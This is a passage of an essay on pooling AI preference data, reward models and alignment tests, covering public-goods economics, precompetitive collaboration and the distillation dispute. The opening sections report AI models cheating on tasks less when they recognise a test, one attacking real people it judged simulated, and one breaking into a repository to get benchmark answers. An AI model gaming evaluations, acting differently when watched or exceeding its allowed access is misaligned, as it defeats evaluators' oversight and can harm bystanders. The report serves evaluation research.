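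The other experiment seems to give a conflicting result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also mentioned behaviour as well as testing, so it may have reduced cheating by revealing the test's purpose, which would fit OpenAI's results.

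If so, public tests probably make the problem worse, because a published test normally comes with a paper explaining what it measures, and later models may learn from that paper. None of these experiments compared public tests with private ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Keeping tests private would not eliminate the problem, because a model can often infer from the situation alone that it is being tested.

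The tests that matter most for alignment, those of honesty, cheating and obedience, are also the most at risk when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Recognition matters less in mathematics, because it doesn't help a model solve a harder equation, although the model could fail on purpose. It also matters less for RewardBench, where contamination is a much bigger concern, because a conventional reward model only scores the text it receives.

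Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

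### Ways to protect a shared test

The simplest protection is a held-out test set that the owner never publishes, so developers see only their scores. This works well for open reward models, which the owner can download and test on its own computers. It works less well for a company's closed model, because the owner usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could record them. The answers also need protection from the models themselves. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data, to get a benchmark's answers. A model being tested at AISI also tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from outside.

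Outsiders also cannot check private test sets for mistakes, as they can with public data. Rotating the questions partly solves this. The owner replaces some questions at each edition and publishes the ones removed, so outsiders can find mistakes after a delay. The questions kept from one edition to the next make scores comparable over time and help reveal leaks. If a model does much better on them than on new questions of similar difficulty, it has probably seen them before. The drawback is the work of writing and checking new questions. Replacing a fifth of RewardBench 2 each year would require about 370, and Malik and colleagues verified every mathematics item by hand.

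Rivals are unlikely to trust one another with the private questions, but a neutral body could hold them, such as a government institute, a non-profit or the proposed industry standards body. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest working example. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026. They will review some of the company's unpublished alignment tests and have access to a handful of models, including their raw reasoning.

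Transluce takes no payment beyond computing and facilities, and it controls what its report says. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. There is some precedent for trusting such arrangements. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance. However, each of these agreements is with a single company, and the keeper of a common test would need similar access to several competitors and be free to publish a bad result about any of them.

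The remaining option is to publish one reward model for training and keep another hidden for testing, as the 2023 LessWrong post suggested. This is meant to address overoptimisation. A developer that saw only the public score would have no reason to stop when true quality began to fall, but a good hidden reward model could show the decline.

For this to work, the two reward models must make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same data tend to give similar scores, so the hidden one should be trained on separate comparisons by different annotators. If both sets of annotators like flattery, neither reward model will catch a sycophantic policy. If developers can query the hidden reward model freely, they can optimize against it by keeping whichever version of their model scores best. The keeper could limit each developer to a few scores per model and round them to the nearest point.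 Those scores would still show a large drop in quality but would not help much in tuning for a higher score.

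## Public goods and free-riding

A developer that expects others to pay for a shared dataset or test has a good reason to wait. Advocates of pooling assume that developers therefore produce too little on their own. Economic theory supports this assumption for material that developers publish, but gives less reason to expect a shortage of data that a company buys for its own use. Nobody seems to have measured how large any shortage is.

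### Public goods and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep out people who don't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first criterion to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. One person's use of a public good, such as national defence, leaves just as much for others, and nobody can keep non-payers out. One person's use of a club good also leaves just as much for others, but its owner can exclude people, as a cinema does.

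A published dataset such as HelpSteer3 is a public good, since any number of developers can download it without leaving less for the rest. A non-commercial licence legally excludes companies, but the publisher may struggle to enforce it against a company that keeps its training data secret. A reward model that customers can only query through an interface is a club good, because the owner can refuse anyone an account and the model doesn't wear out with use, though each query takes some computing. A members-only pool is also a club good, as long as no member leaks the files.

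Public tests are harder to classify. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats them as public goods. But because they wear out with use, they are also a little like fishing grounds, which are open to anyone but depleted by heavy use.

Whether a good is public can change with technology and law. Radio was a public good until digital broadcasting made it practical to shut out non-payers. Preference data starts out private and becomes a public good only when its owner publishes it. The theory of public goods therefore explains why a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would hesitate to pay for data that its rivals will get free, but not why it would buy too little data for its own use.

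In principle, a vendor could supply developers with shared data without a pool. It could spend $10 million on a dataset, sell copies to five developers for $3 million each and make a $5 million profit. But a standard dataset is worth less to a developer than comparisons of its own models' answers. A high price would also exclude a university that could use the data well, even though providing another copy costs almost nothing.

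### How much a group should buy

Samuelson's condition gives the right amount of a public good. The group should keep adding to the supply until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A marginal benefit is what one member gains from a little more of the good, and the marginal cost is what that extra amount costs. The benefits are added together because all members use the same data.

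Suppose another thousand preference comparisons would cost $20,000 and be worth $6,000 to each of five developers. They would be worth $30,000 to the group, so the group should buy them. But a developer deciding alone would not pay $20,000 for a $6,000 benefit. Further comparisons become less useful as the dataset grows, and the group should stop buying when another thousand would be worth only $4,000 to each developer, or $20,000 in total.

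The economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often provide much less of a public good than would be best for their members. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all benefit from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the same tariff with or without paying dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide the outcome. A self-interested farmer therefore doesn't pay, and the organisation may never form.

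Olson argues that a group can cooperate if it is small or if it has selective incentives. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, and each can see that its choices affect the others, so they have a reason to bargain. In a group of a million, a member gets a millionth of the benefit, and nobody would notice if it stopped contributing. A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has contributed. Professional associations, for example, attract members with journals and insurance as well as lobbying.

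The small number of leading AI developers is therefore encouraging. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. Its work benefits every driver, but three large insurers with 80% of the market could organise it much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Trout adds that insurers seldom cooperate like this.

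### Five developers and one dataset

Suppose a dataset would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Its total value would be $20 million, twice the cost, so it would be worth making. But a developer that paid alone would lose $6 million. The table shows what happens if the paying developers split the cost equally and publish the dataset.

| Developers paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
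|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | – |
| 4 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $3.3 million | $0.7 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $5.0 million | −$1.0 million | $4 million |
| 1 | $10.0 million | −$6.0 million | $4 million |

If all five developers pay, each nets $2 million. But a developer that doesn't pay while the other four do nets $4 million, so each would prefer to be that developer.

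The project can survive free-riding if three of the five developers pay. Each payer would net about $700,000, and if one left, the other two would lose money by continuing. A payer that knows its withdrawal would end the project is therefore better off staying. It is hard to settle which three pay, because the other two would each gain about six times as much as a payer. All five may hold out in the hope of being one of those two, and then nobody gets the dataset.

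The developers could instead agree that nobody pays unless all five sign. A developer that refused would then get nothing, so signing would be its best choice. But the threat to cancel the project may not be believable, because the other four could still profit by going ahead without it. Restricting the dataset to members would be more reliable, because an outsider would get nothing even if the project went ahead. This is the main attraction of a club good.

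A larger group makes cooperation harder. If the same $20 million in benefits were spread over 50 small developers, each would gain $400,000, and at least 26 would have to pay for any payer to gain more than it paid.

The example also assumes that each developer knows what the data is worth to the others. In practice, a developer could understate what the data is worth to it in order to pay less. Economists have designed payment rules that give participants an incentive to report their true values, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that these rules require large payments.

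People free-ride less in experiments than this theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students each get €10 and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each student ends up with €20, but a student who keeps the €10 while the others put in everything ends up with €28. A purely selfish player would put in nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that total contributions are usually 40–60% of the best possible amount. Contributions fall as the game is repeated and rise when players can talk face to face. Companies may behave more selfishly than students, but regular meetings between developers would probably reduce free-riding.

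The problem for the largest companies may be duplication rather than undersupply. If the dataset were worth $12 million to each of the five, each would buy its own, and together they would spend $50 million on something they could have had for $10 million. This is probably closer to the situation of companies that already spend heavily on preference data, while smaller developers are more like those in the original example. In practice, the waste would be less than $40 million, because each company's own data would suit its models better than a common set.

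### Why some companies pay alone

If the dataset is instead worth $12 million to one developer and still $4 million to each of the other four, the first developer can pay the whole $10 million and net $2 million. The others net $4 million each without paying, so the developer that values the data most gains the least. Olson calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small" and says it has appeared in military alliances and international organisations.

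Sales of complementary products help explain why companies such as NVIDIA release preference data that their competitors can use. Cheaper or better data makes NVIDIA's chips more useful, and if free data helps more organisations train models, some of them will buy more chips. Britain once paid for many of its lighthouses in a similar way. Ships could use the light without paying, but their owners had to pay dues when the ships used British ports.

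Developers can train on NVIDIA's data using another company's chips, so a rival chipmaker can benefit without contributing. But NVIDIA sells so many of the chips used for AI that it can expect to get much of the extra business.

A release can also benefit the donor in ways that don't depend on chip sales. It can build the company's reputation among researchers and help it recruit people who want to publish their work. It can also make the donor's formats and models standard, much as other developers built on Skywork's early reward model. The donor can then more easily use other people's work and hire people who already know its tools. These motives are plausible but undocumented, because companies rarely publish calculations of what a release earned them.

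Releases like these are evidence that some developers will supply public data. But a donor decides what to supply according to its own interests, and it will tend to stop too early. Suppose the developer that paid $10 million could spend another $5 million on improvements worth $3 million to itself and $2 million to each of the other four developers. The improvements would be worth $11 million in total, but the donor would lose $2 million by paying for them, so it would leave the dataset as it is.

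Donors' interests also affect what the shared data covers. NVIDIA's latest preference dataset is strong on science, programming and several languages, which are useful to customers building products. The French government paid for French-language data. A company has less reason to publish comparisons that teach models to contradict their users, even if those would do more for safety.

Developers that share preference data can also change their minds, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done since 2022. Their data may be worth more to them now that they have popular chatbots to protect, and publishing it would help their rivals more than it did before.

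### Two reasons for undersupply

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, make the most direct case that developers undersupply preference data. They propose a national data trust, a public body that would hold human feedback and text scraped from the internet, and license both to commercial developers for a share of revenue. The trust would instead publish "safety-enhancing" data, such as comparisons that make models less harmful, so that anyone could train on it or check it for problems. It would also fund or organise the collection of this data.

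Chan and colleagues argue that safety is a public good because people can benefit from an AI system being safe without paying for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Developers may therefore leave others to collect the data that makes models safe and use their own time to gain customers. The paper cites Microsoft, the first major company to add a chatbot to its search engine, whose chatbot then behaved aggressively. The example suggests that Microsoft hurried, but not that it was waiting for someone else's data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on how customers respond to unsafe products, which they say needs more study.

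The argument gives two reasons for undersupply, which call for different remedies. First, other developers can copy published data, so whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. *Position* (2025), which argues that regulators should make leading AI companies release small versions of their models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow for the same point about inventions. Second, the public bears some of the harm from unsafe models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people whose likenesses appear in fake sexual images. They suffer even if they have never used the product, so the company may have too little reason to prevent the harm.

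Sharing the cost of safety data through a pool can fix free-riding among developers, but it doesn't make them count harm to other people. Suppose the data costs $10 million and is worth $1.5 million to each of five developers and $20 million to the public. The developers would gain only $7.5 million between them, so even a perfectly organised pool would not buy it. For data like this, somebody would have to represent the public's interest, either by paying part of the cost or by making developers pay for the harm.

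### Cooperation between competitors

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies might invest too little in safety even if they would all prefer a safer industry. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, and they may all end up in roughly the same competitive positions with riskier products. Other industries avoid this partly because regulation and liability make unsafe products costly.

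Their test for whether a company will cooperate applies well to data sharing. A company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance that the other company cooperates. The letters a and b are what the first company gets from cooperating when the other does or does not. The letters c and d are what it gets from holding back in the same two cases.

Suppose two developers can each publish a dataset that costs $5 million to make and is worth $4 million to each of them. If both publish, each gets $8 million in value for $5 million, a net gain of $3 million. If only one publishes, it loses $1 million and the other gains $4 million. If neither publishes, both get nothing. Each developer is therefore $1 million better off holding back, whatever the other does, so even developers that trust each other completely have no financial reason to publish.

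Now suppose that only a developer that contributes can use the other's data. A developer that holds back then gains nothing, and contributing is worthwhile if p is above 25%. Trust matters here because the club's rules remove the gain from free-riding.

Askell and colleagues say five conditions favour cooperation: high trust, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that exploits the rest, and a large loss when nobody cooperates. They also note that companies interact repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect retaliation later. Their suggestions include creating and sharing datasets for safety research and agreeing on common benchmarks, as long as the work complies with antitrust law.

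The paper deliberately considers a pessimistic case. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though the researchers note that later companies sometimes do better, partly by free-riding on the leader's research. It also mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which the researchers don't believe. Sharing data would solve only part of the problem, since a company in a hurry could skip safety testing even if all the training data were free. Shared data would help mainly by reducing what a careful company has to spend to keep up with a careless one.

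LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, reach similar conclusions from a simulation of 100 AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines. In their model, a group succeeds only if enough members contribute, much as the dataset needed three payers. If too few do, everyone risks losing part of what they have. A member whose contribution would make the difference should contribute if

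cost of contributing < perceived chance of a loss × share lost

with the cost measured as a share of the member's resources. If members see a 50% chance of losing a fifth of their resources, contributing is worthwhile at up to 10%. Cooperation did best in small groups with low costs and a high perceived risk. The model isn't about data, but it suggests that developers who doubt that a shared failure would hurt them will be hard to recruit to a pool.

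### Whether safety pays for itself

One might object that developers already have good commercial reasons to make models safe. Customers dislike chatbots that insult them or invent facts, and an accident can damage a company's reputation. If customers pay for safety, companies will buy the data they need without outside help.

The objection is fairly persuasive for everyday failures. Trout notes that a company that stopped its models from presenting false claims as fact would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals. Trout expects competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing frequent accidents that harm customers, because doing so is hard to separate from making a better product.

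A recent theoretical model gives this view partial support. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Both the provider and the businesses can collect safety data, including preference data. The cost to a business of serving its customers is

a + b/n^β

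where n is the effective amount of safety data and b/n^β is the part of the cost that more data can remove. The exponent β determines how quickly data helps. If it is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves that part of the cost.

The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because each can win customers from the others by having fewer accidents. But the provider may invest too little, because its data benefits all the businesses and it gets back only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose it could spend $6 million on data that would raise the businesses' profits by $10 million, but would recover only $5 million in fees. It would lose $1 million, so it would not collect the data.

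This second result matters more for pooling because leading AI developers are mostly in the provider's position. It doesn't depend on free-riding between developers, since Tsoy's main model has only one developer. Each business's own safety data helps only that business, so the businesses may all pay for similar data that the provider could have collected once. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and, in the main model, assumes that the businesses bear the whole cost of accidents. The results are therefore most relevant to ordinary mistakes, where the case for relying on the market is strongest.

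The objection is weaker when customers can't see the danger, when the harm falls on other people, or when an accident is so rare that preventing it wins no sales. Competition could also make sycophancy worse by pushing developers towards data that rewards flattery. A chatbot that flatters its users too obviously can embarrass its maker, so companies have some reason to resist this pressure, but they have little reason to correct subtler flattery.

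Trout thinks the most serious undersupply is in exploratory safety research, because it has high initial costs and rivals can easily copy the results. Trout doesn't count RLHF as exploratory, describing it as an established technique that companies have extensively refined. This counts against the claim that developers are short of ordinary preference data, and suggests that a fund for AI safety might do more good by paying for new methods.

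### What nobody has measured

None of this research measures how much preference data developers would produce if they took account of everyone who benefits. To estimate that, an economist would need to know what companies now spend, how much another batch of comparisons would improve each company's models, and how much the public would gain. Companies keep most of the data on spending and model improvement private, and the public's gain is hard to put a price on.

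The closest thing to a measurement in Trout's paper is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. They were giving an informed opinion about the whole field, not about preference data specifically. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, although the company did not fund the paper.

Esposito and Zhang use records of more than 1,000 credentialed professionals on the hiring platform micro1 to document the extra pay that the most skilled evaluators command. High pay shows that good tests are expensive, but not that too few exist.

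Esposito and Zhang use a formula to argue that tests are undersupplied. They assume that a test's producer receives only a share α of the test's value to society, and so stops spending while further improvements would still be worthwhile. The shortfall could be large. If a test's value rises with the square root of the money spent on it, a producer that receives half the value will spend only a quarter of the ideal amount. But Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α, so the size of the real shortfall is unknown.

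The French government's project is a small test of whether paying for a public dataset fills an unmet need. It filled a gap left by voluntary releases, but few people have so far reported using the data to train models. Under Samuelson's condition, missing data is undersupplied only if it would be worth more to its users than it costs, so a gap in what is public doesn't by itself prove undersupply.

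## What counts as precompetitive, and why developers keep secrets

A developer can contribute its fair share to a pool and still lose by joining, because the pool also improves its rivals' products. Work is precompetitive when each participant gains more from the result than it loses by rivals having it too. Data on refusing plainly dangerous requests mostly meets this test, while comparisons of computer code mostly do not. Much of what developers own falls in between, and what counts as precompetitive changes as their products change.

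### Where the idea comes from

American companies were doing joint research decades ago. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* mentions major projects in pharmaceutical manufacturing and petrochemicals. The best-known example is SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH*, the companies founded it in 1987 with support from the US Department of Defense, a year after the United States lost its lead in chip sales to Japan. A 1984 law had made such research easier under competition rules.

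William Spencer, a former chairman of SEMATECH, described the consortium to a workshop on turning genetic research into medical products. The National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* records that the members made up about 75% of the American semiconductor industry, and that the federal government paid a little under half of the initial budget of about $200 million. The members were wary at first. One engineer's company told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." But the engineers soon found that their companies had been working separately on the same problems and could solve them together for much less.

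SEMATECH also shifted early on from joint work between rival chipmakers to work with their equipment suppliers. Better equipment helped every member, and they could still compete on the chips they made with it. Drug companies have drawn a similar line between early science, which they sometimes share, and the drugs they sell.

The evidence that SEMATECH worked is weaker than its reputation suggests. The United States regained its lead by the mid-1990s, but Spencer acknowledged that tariffs, exchange rates and technology had also changed. *SEMATECH Revisited* counts only three studies of its effects with any claim to rigour. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes how an earlier consortium, MCC, had trouble because its members wanted quicker commercial returns than long-term research could provide. A pool of preference data would avoid that problem,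 since a developer can train on the comparisons as soon as it receives them, but its rivals can do the same.

### A test for joint work

The definition can be written as a sum:

net gain from joining = value of the material − share of the cost − (loss per rival × number of rivals)

The loss per rival is the profit a developer gives up because one competitor has the material too. In the earlier example of a $10 million dataset worth $4 million to each of five developers, each nets $2 million if all five split the cost equally, before counting this loss. If sharing with each of the four rivals costs a member $0.3 million in profit, the member still gains $0.8 million. At $0.5 million per rival it gains nothing, and at $0.7 million it loses $0.8 million.

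Joining is a worse deal for a leading developer. Suppose its own data already gives it three-quarters of the benefit. The pool is then worth only $1 million to it, so it loses $1 million on its $2 million share even if no rival takes any of its customers. It also has more customers to lose, and its rivals have more catching up to do. The developers whose material would help the others most therefore have the weakest reason to join, unless the pool charges them less or pays them for what they contribute.

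A developer also has to consider what happens if it refuses. Suppose the loss is $0.4 million per rival. Each member of the full pool then nets $0.4 million. If one developer stays out and the other four go ahead, those four still make a small profit, while the outsider loses $1.6 million to better-equipped rivals. It would be $2 million better off if it joined. Competition can therefore push companies into a pool they would rather did not exist, provided the pool is viable without them.

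Nobody seems to have published estimates of these losses for preference data, so the test can only sort cases roughly. The loss should be small when the material lowers costs or prevents accidents, and large when customers would switch products because of it.

### Hard cases

Refusals of plainly dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent, are the easiest data to share. All the main companies want their models to refuse these requests, and few customers choose a chatbot for how well it does so. Companies have more reason to keep data on borderline requests secret. A nurse who asks about lethal doses will prefer a model that answers, so a company whose model can distinguish a nurse from a poisoner has an advantage worth protecting. A shared pool could begin with refusals of plainly dangerous requests, though some of the rejected answers might be too dangerous to circulate.

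Annotator guidelines contain both precompetitive material and material a developer may want to keep secret. Advice on checking facts, or on not mistaking length for quality, would improve every developer's data and reveal little to rivals. Pages about particular features are more sensitive because they describe what the company wants its next model to do. A company could publish the general advice without those pages.

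Expert judgements are expensive, so developers would save a lot by sharing the cost, but these judgements also tend to concern the skills that customers pay for. Judgements about code are not precompetitive for companies that sell coding tools. Whether doctors' comparisons are precompetitive depends on who is joining, because a developer with no medical product would lose little by sharing them, while one that sells to hospitals could lose a great deal. Comparisons that teach a model not to recommend a fatal combination of drugs are probably precompetitive for both.

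User feedback is difficult to share because a company with a popular chatbot receives a steady supply that a smaller rival can't buy. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists conversations that people submit as feedback, or agree to let the company train on, among its training data. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to use consumers' conversations to improve its own services unless they opt out, but do not obviously allow it to give those conversations to competitors.

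Data that shapes a model's character, such as its tone, humour and readiness to disagree, is probably the least suitable for a pool. Users notice a model's manner immediately, and a rival could use the data to imitate it. Companies would also save little by sharing this data, because each wants its model to sound distinctive. A test that detects flattery is more suitable to share, since each company can still choose the rest of its model's manner.

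Finished reward models are risky to give away because a rival can use one to score unlimited new answers, producing preference data without paying annotators. If a company built its reward model from a private model, publishing the reward model also reveals nearly all of that private model. The company could build a version from an open model instead, but this takes extra work and the result may be less accurate. The loss may still be smaller than companies fear, since another developer's reward model often does little to improve a policy in RLHF. Allowing members to query a reward model without downloading it would reduce the risk further, especially with a limit on the number of queries.

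### Why the line moves

The kinds of material that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 became more sensitive once the companies had popular chatbots to protect. Coding has also become more sensitive as it has gone from one of many things a language model could do to a product in its own right.

Material can also become easier to share over time. Comparisons of ordinary helpful answers were scarce in 2022, but anyone can now download millions of them, so a company would give up little by sharing its own. A pool could therefore ask members for data that is a year or two old. Newcomers would benefit more than leading developers, whose models are now too advanced for it to help much.

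A pool that lets members choose what to contribute may mostly receive what they no longer need. SEMATECH had a similar problem with staff. Spencer said the consortium depended on companies sending their best people, and that companies had to reward them when they returned or risk losing them to competitors. A data pool would also need to reward good contributions, such as by giving members access in proportion to how useful their contributions are.

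### What secrecy protects

The most valuable secret is usually the recipe, meaning which comparisons a company buys, how it instructs annotators, what it discards and in what order it trains. A competitor can hire the same vendor, but it would have to repeat many failed experiments to find the recipe. Once competitors know the recipe, they can easily copy it, and the company has no practical way to take it back.

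Data can also reveal a company's plans. If a company commissions thousands of comparisons of legal contracts, its rivals can guess what it will sell next, and they may respond quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

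Some secrecy protects companies from legal trouble. A published dataset might show that a developer had trained on a competitor's answers in breach of contract, or on conversations that contained personal details. Comparisons of answers about self-harm could become evidence in a lawsuit of what a company knew about its model's failures. This secrecy is harder to defend, because the public has good reason to want that information. But a company's lawyers would still give the legal risk heavy weight when deciding whether to approve a contribution.

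### Contracts that limit training

OpenAI and Anthropic let customers own the answers their models produce, but restrict what customers may train with them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses bans customers from training competing models, with an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them to others. A reward model might qualify, since it sorts answers by quality, but a developer that gave it to a pool would be distributing it and would lose the exception. The ban would then apply if the reward model counted as a competitor to OpenAI's products, which the agreement doesn't settle.

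Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude to train competing models and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. The second prohibition could matter more to a pool, because a university that contributed comparisons written or judged by Claude might violate it without training a chatbot itself, if other members used the comparisons to train theirs.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives two reasons for restricting training on Claude's answers. The first is safety, because a model trained on them won't have Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. The second is commercial, because customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The same page allows specialised tools, such as ones that sort content or detect anomalies, and says that Anthropic can permit other training in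 writing. A pool's organisers could therefore ask for permission in advance. On safety grounds, Anthropic would have more reason to grant it for refusals and tests than for general answers, but the commercial reason applies to anything that improves a rival's product.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American models, which the models' owners forbid in their terms.

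Accusations go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI and Google had also reported campaigns by Chinese companies.

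The American government then took up the complaint. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

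China's commerce ministry denied in the summer that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the publishers of open models invite that use, so it is a poor comparison with the use of thousands of false accounts.

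People disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are little data for training a language model. That is a fair criticism of the attention DeepSeek received, but MiniMax's total was almost ninety times as large.

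The dispute has made voluntary sharing less likely, because a company that spends money to stop rivals using its model as a judge will not readily give them a reward model. But the dispute has also led competitors to cooperate on defence. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. This easily passes the precompetitive test, because the same proxy services resell access to several companies' models, and no company loses customers it wanted when another blocks a fraudulent account. As with SEMATECH, a foreign competitor has given American rivals a reason to work together and to keep what they produce away from everyone else.

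### Open-weight models

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI, which has an open model of its own, took a more qualified position. A spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was not an argument against openness, but that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models and managing their risks.

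Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they stand to benefit. Amodei's argument may still be right, since nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

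Neither company's position rules out sharing preference data or tests, because these are not models. It is less clear whether either position rules out releasing a downloadable reward model. Its owner could not withdraw or correct copies that others had downloaded, but a model that only scores answers is less directly useful to a criminal than one that writes them.

### Sharing reward models and competing on scale

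The 2023 post that called for open reward models argued that companies could publish them and stay competitive, partly because of their computing power. Computing power still matters, and a reward model would not make up for a large loss of it. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

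But developers now also compete on later training. All three campaigns that Anthropic described targeted coding, tool use or the ability to carry out long tasks, skills that developers build largely in later training. By late November, tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). New American limits on computing also contributed, so it is hard to know how much the blocks achieved. Even small amounts of material can be worth collecting. AsiaOne reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to improve a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

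Most of this evidence concerns answers and written reasoning, which a developer can imitate directly. Only DeepSeek's grading requests used another company's model as a judge, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. This is therefore stronger evidence for the commercial value of later training than for that of preference data. Even so, the post's argument is only partly right. A company with far more computing power could probably survive giving away its reward model, but it would give up part of its lead and would need some benefit in return.

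### When one company's failure hurts the others

That benefit is most likely protection from other companies' accidents. If someone used one company's chatbot to plan an attack, lawmakers might restrict all chatbots, and customers might stop trusting any of them. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to help make its rivals' chatbots safer.

This can change the result of the test. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost every other developer $50 million. If shared refusal data halved that chance, each rival that used the data would save every other developer an expected $0.5 million. A developer with four rivals would gain $2 million from their improved safety, on top of the $2 million it already nets in the five-developer example. It could lose up to $1 million of business to each rival and still break even, twice as much as before.

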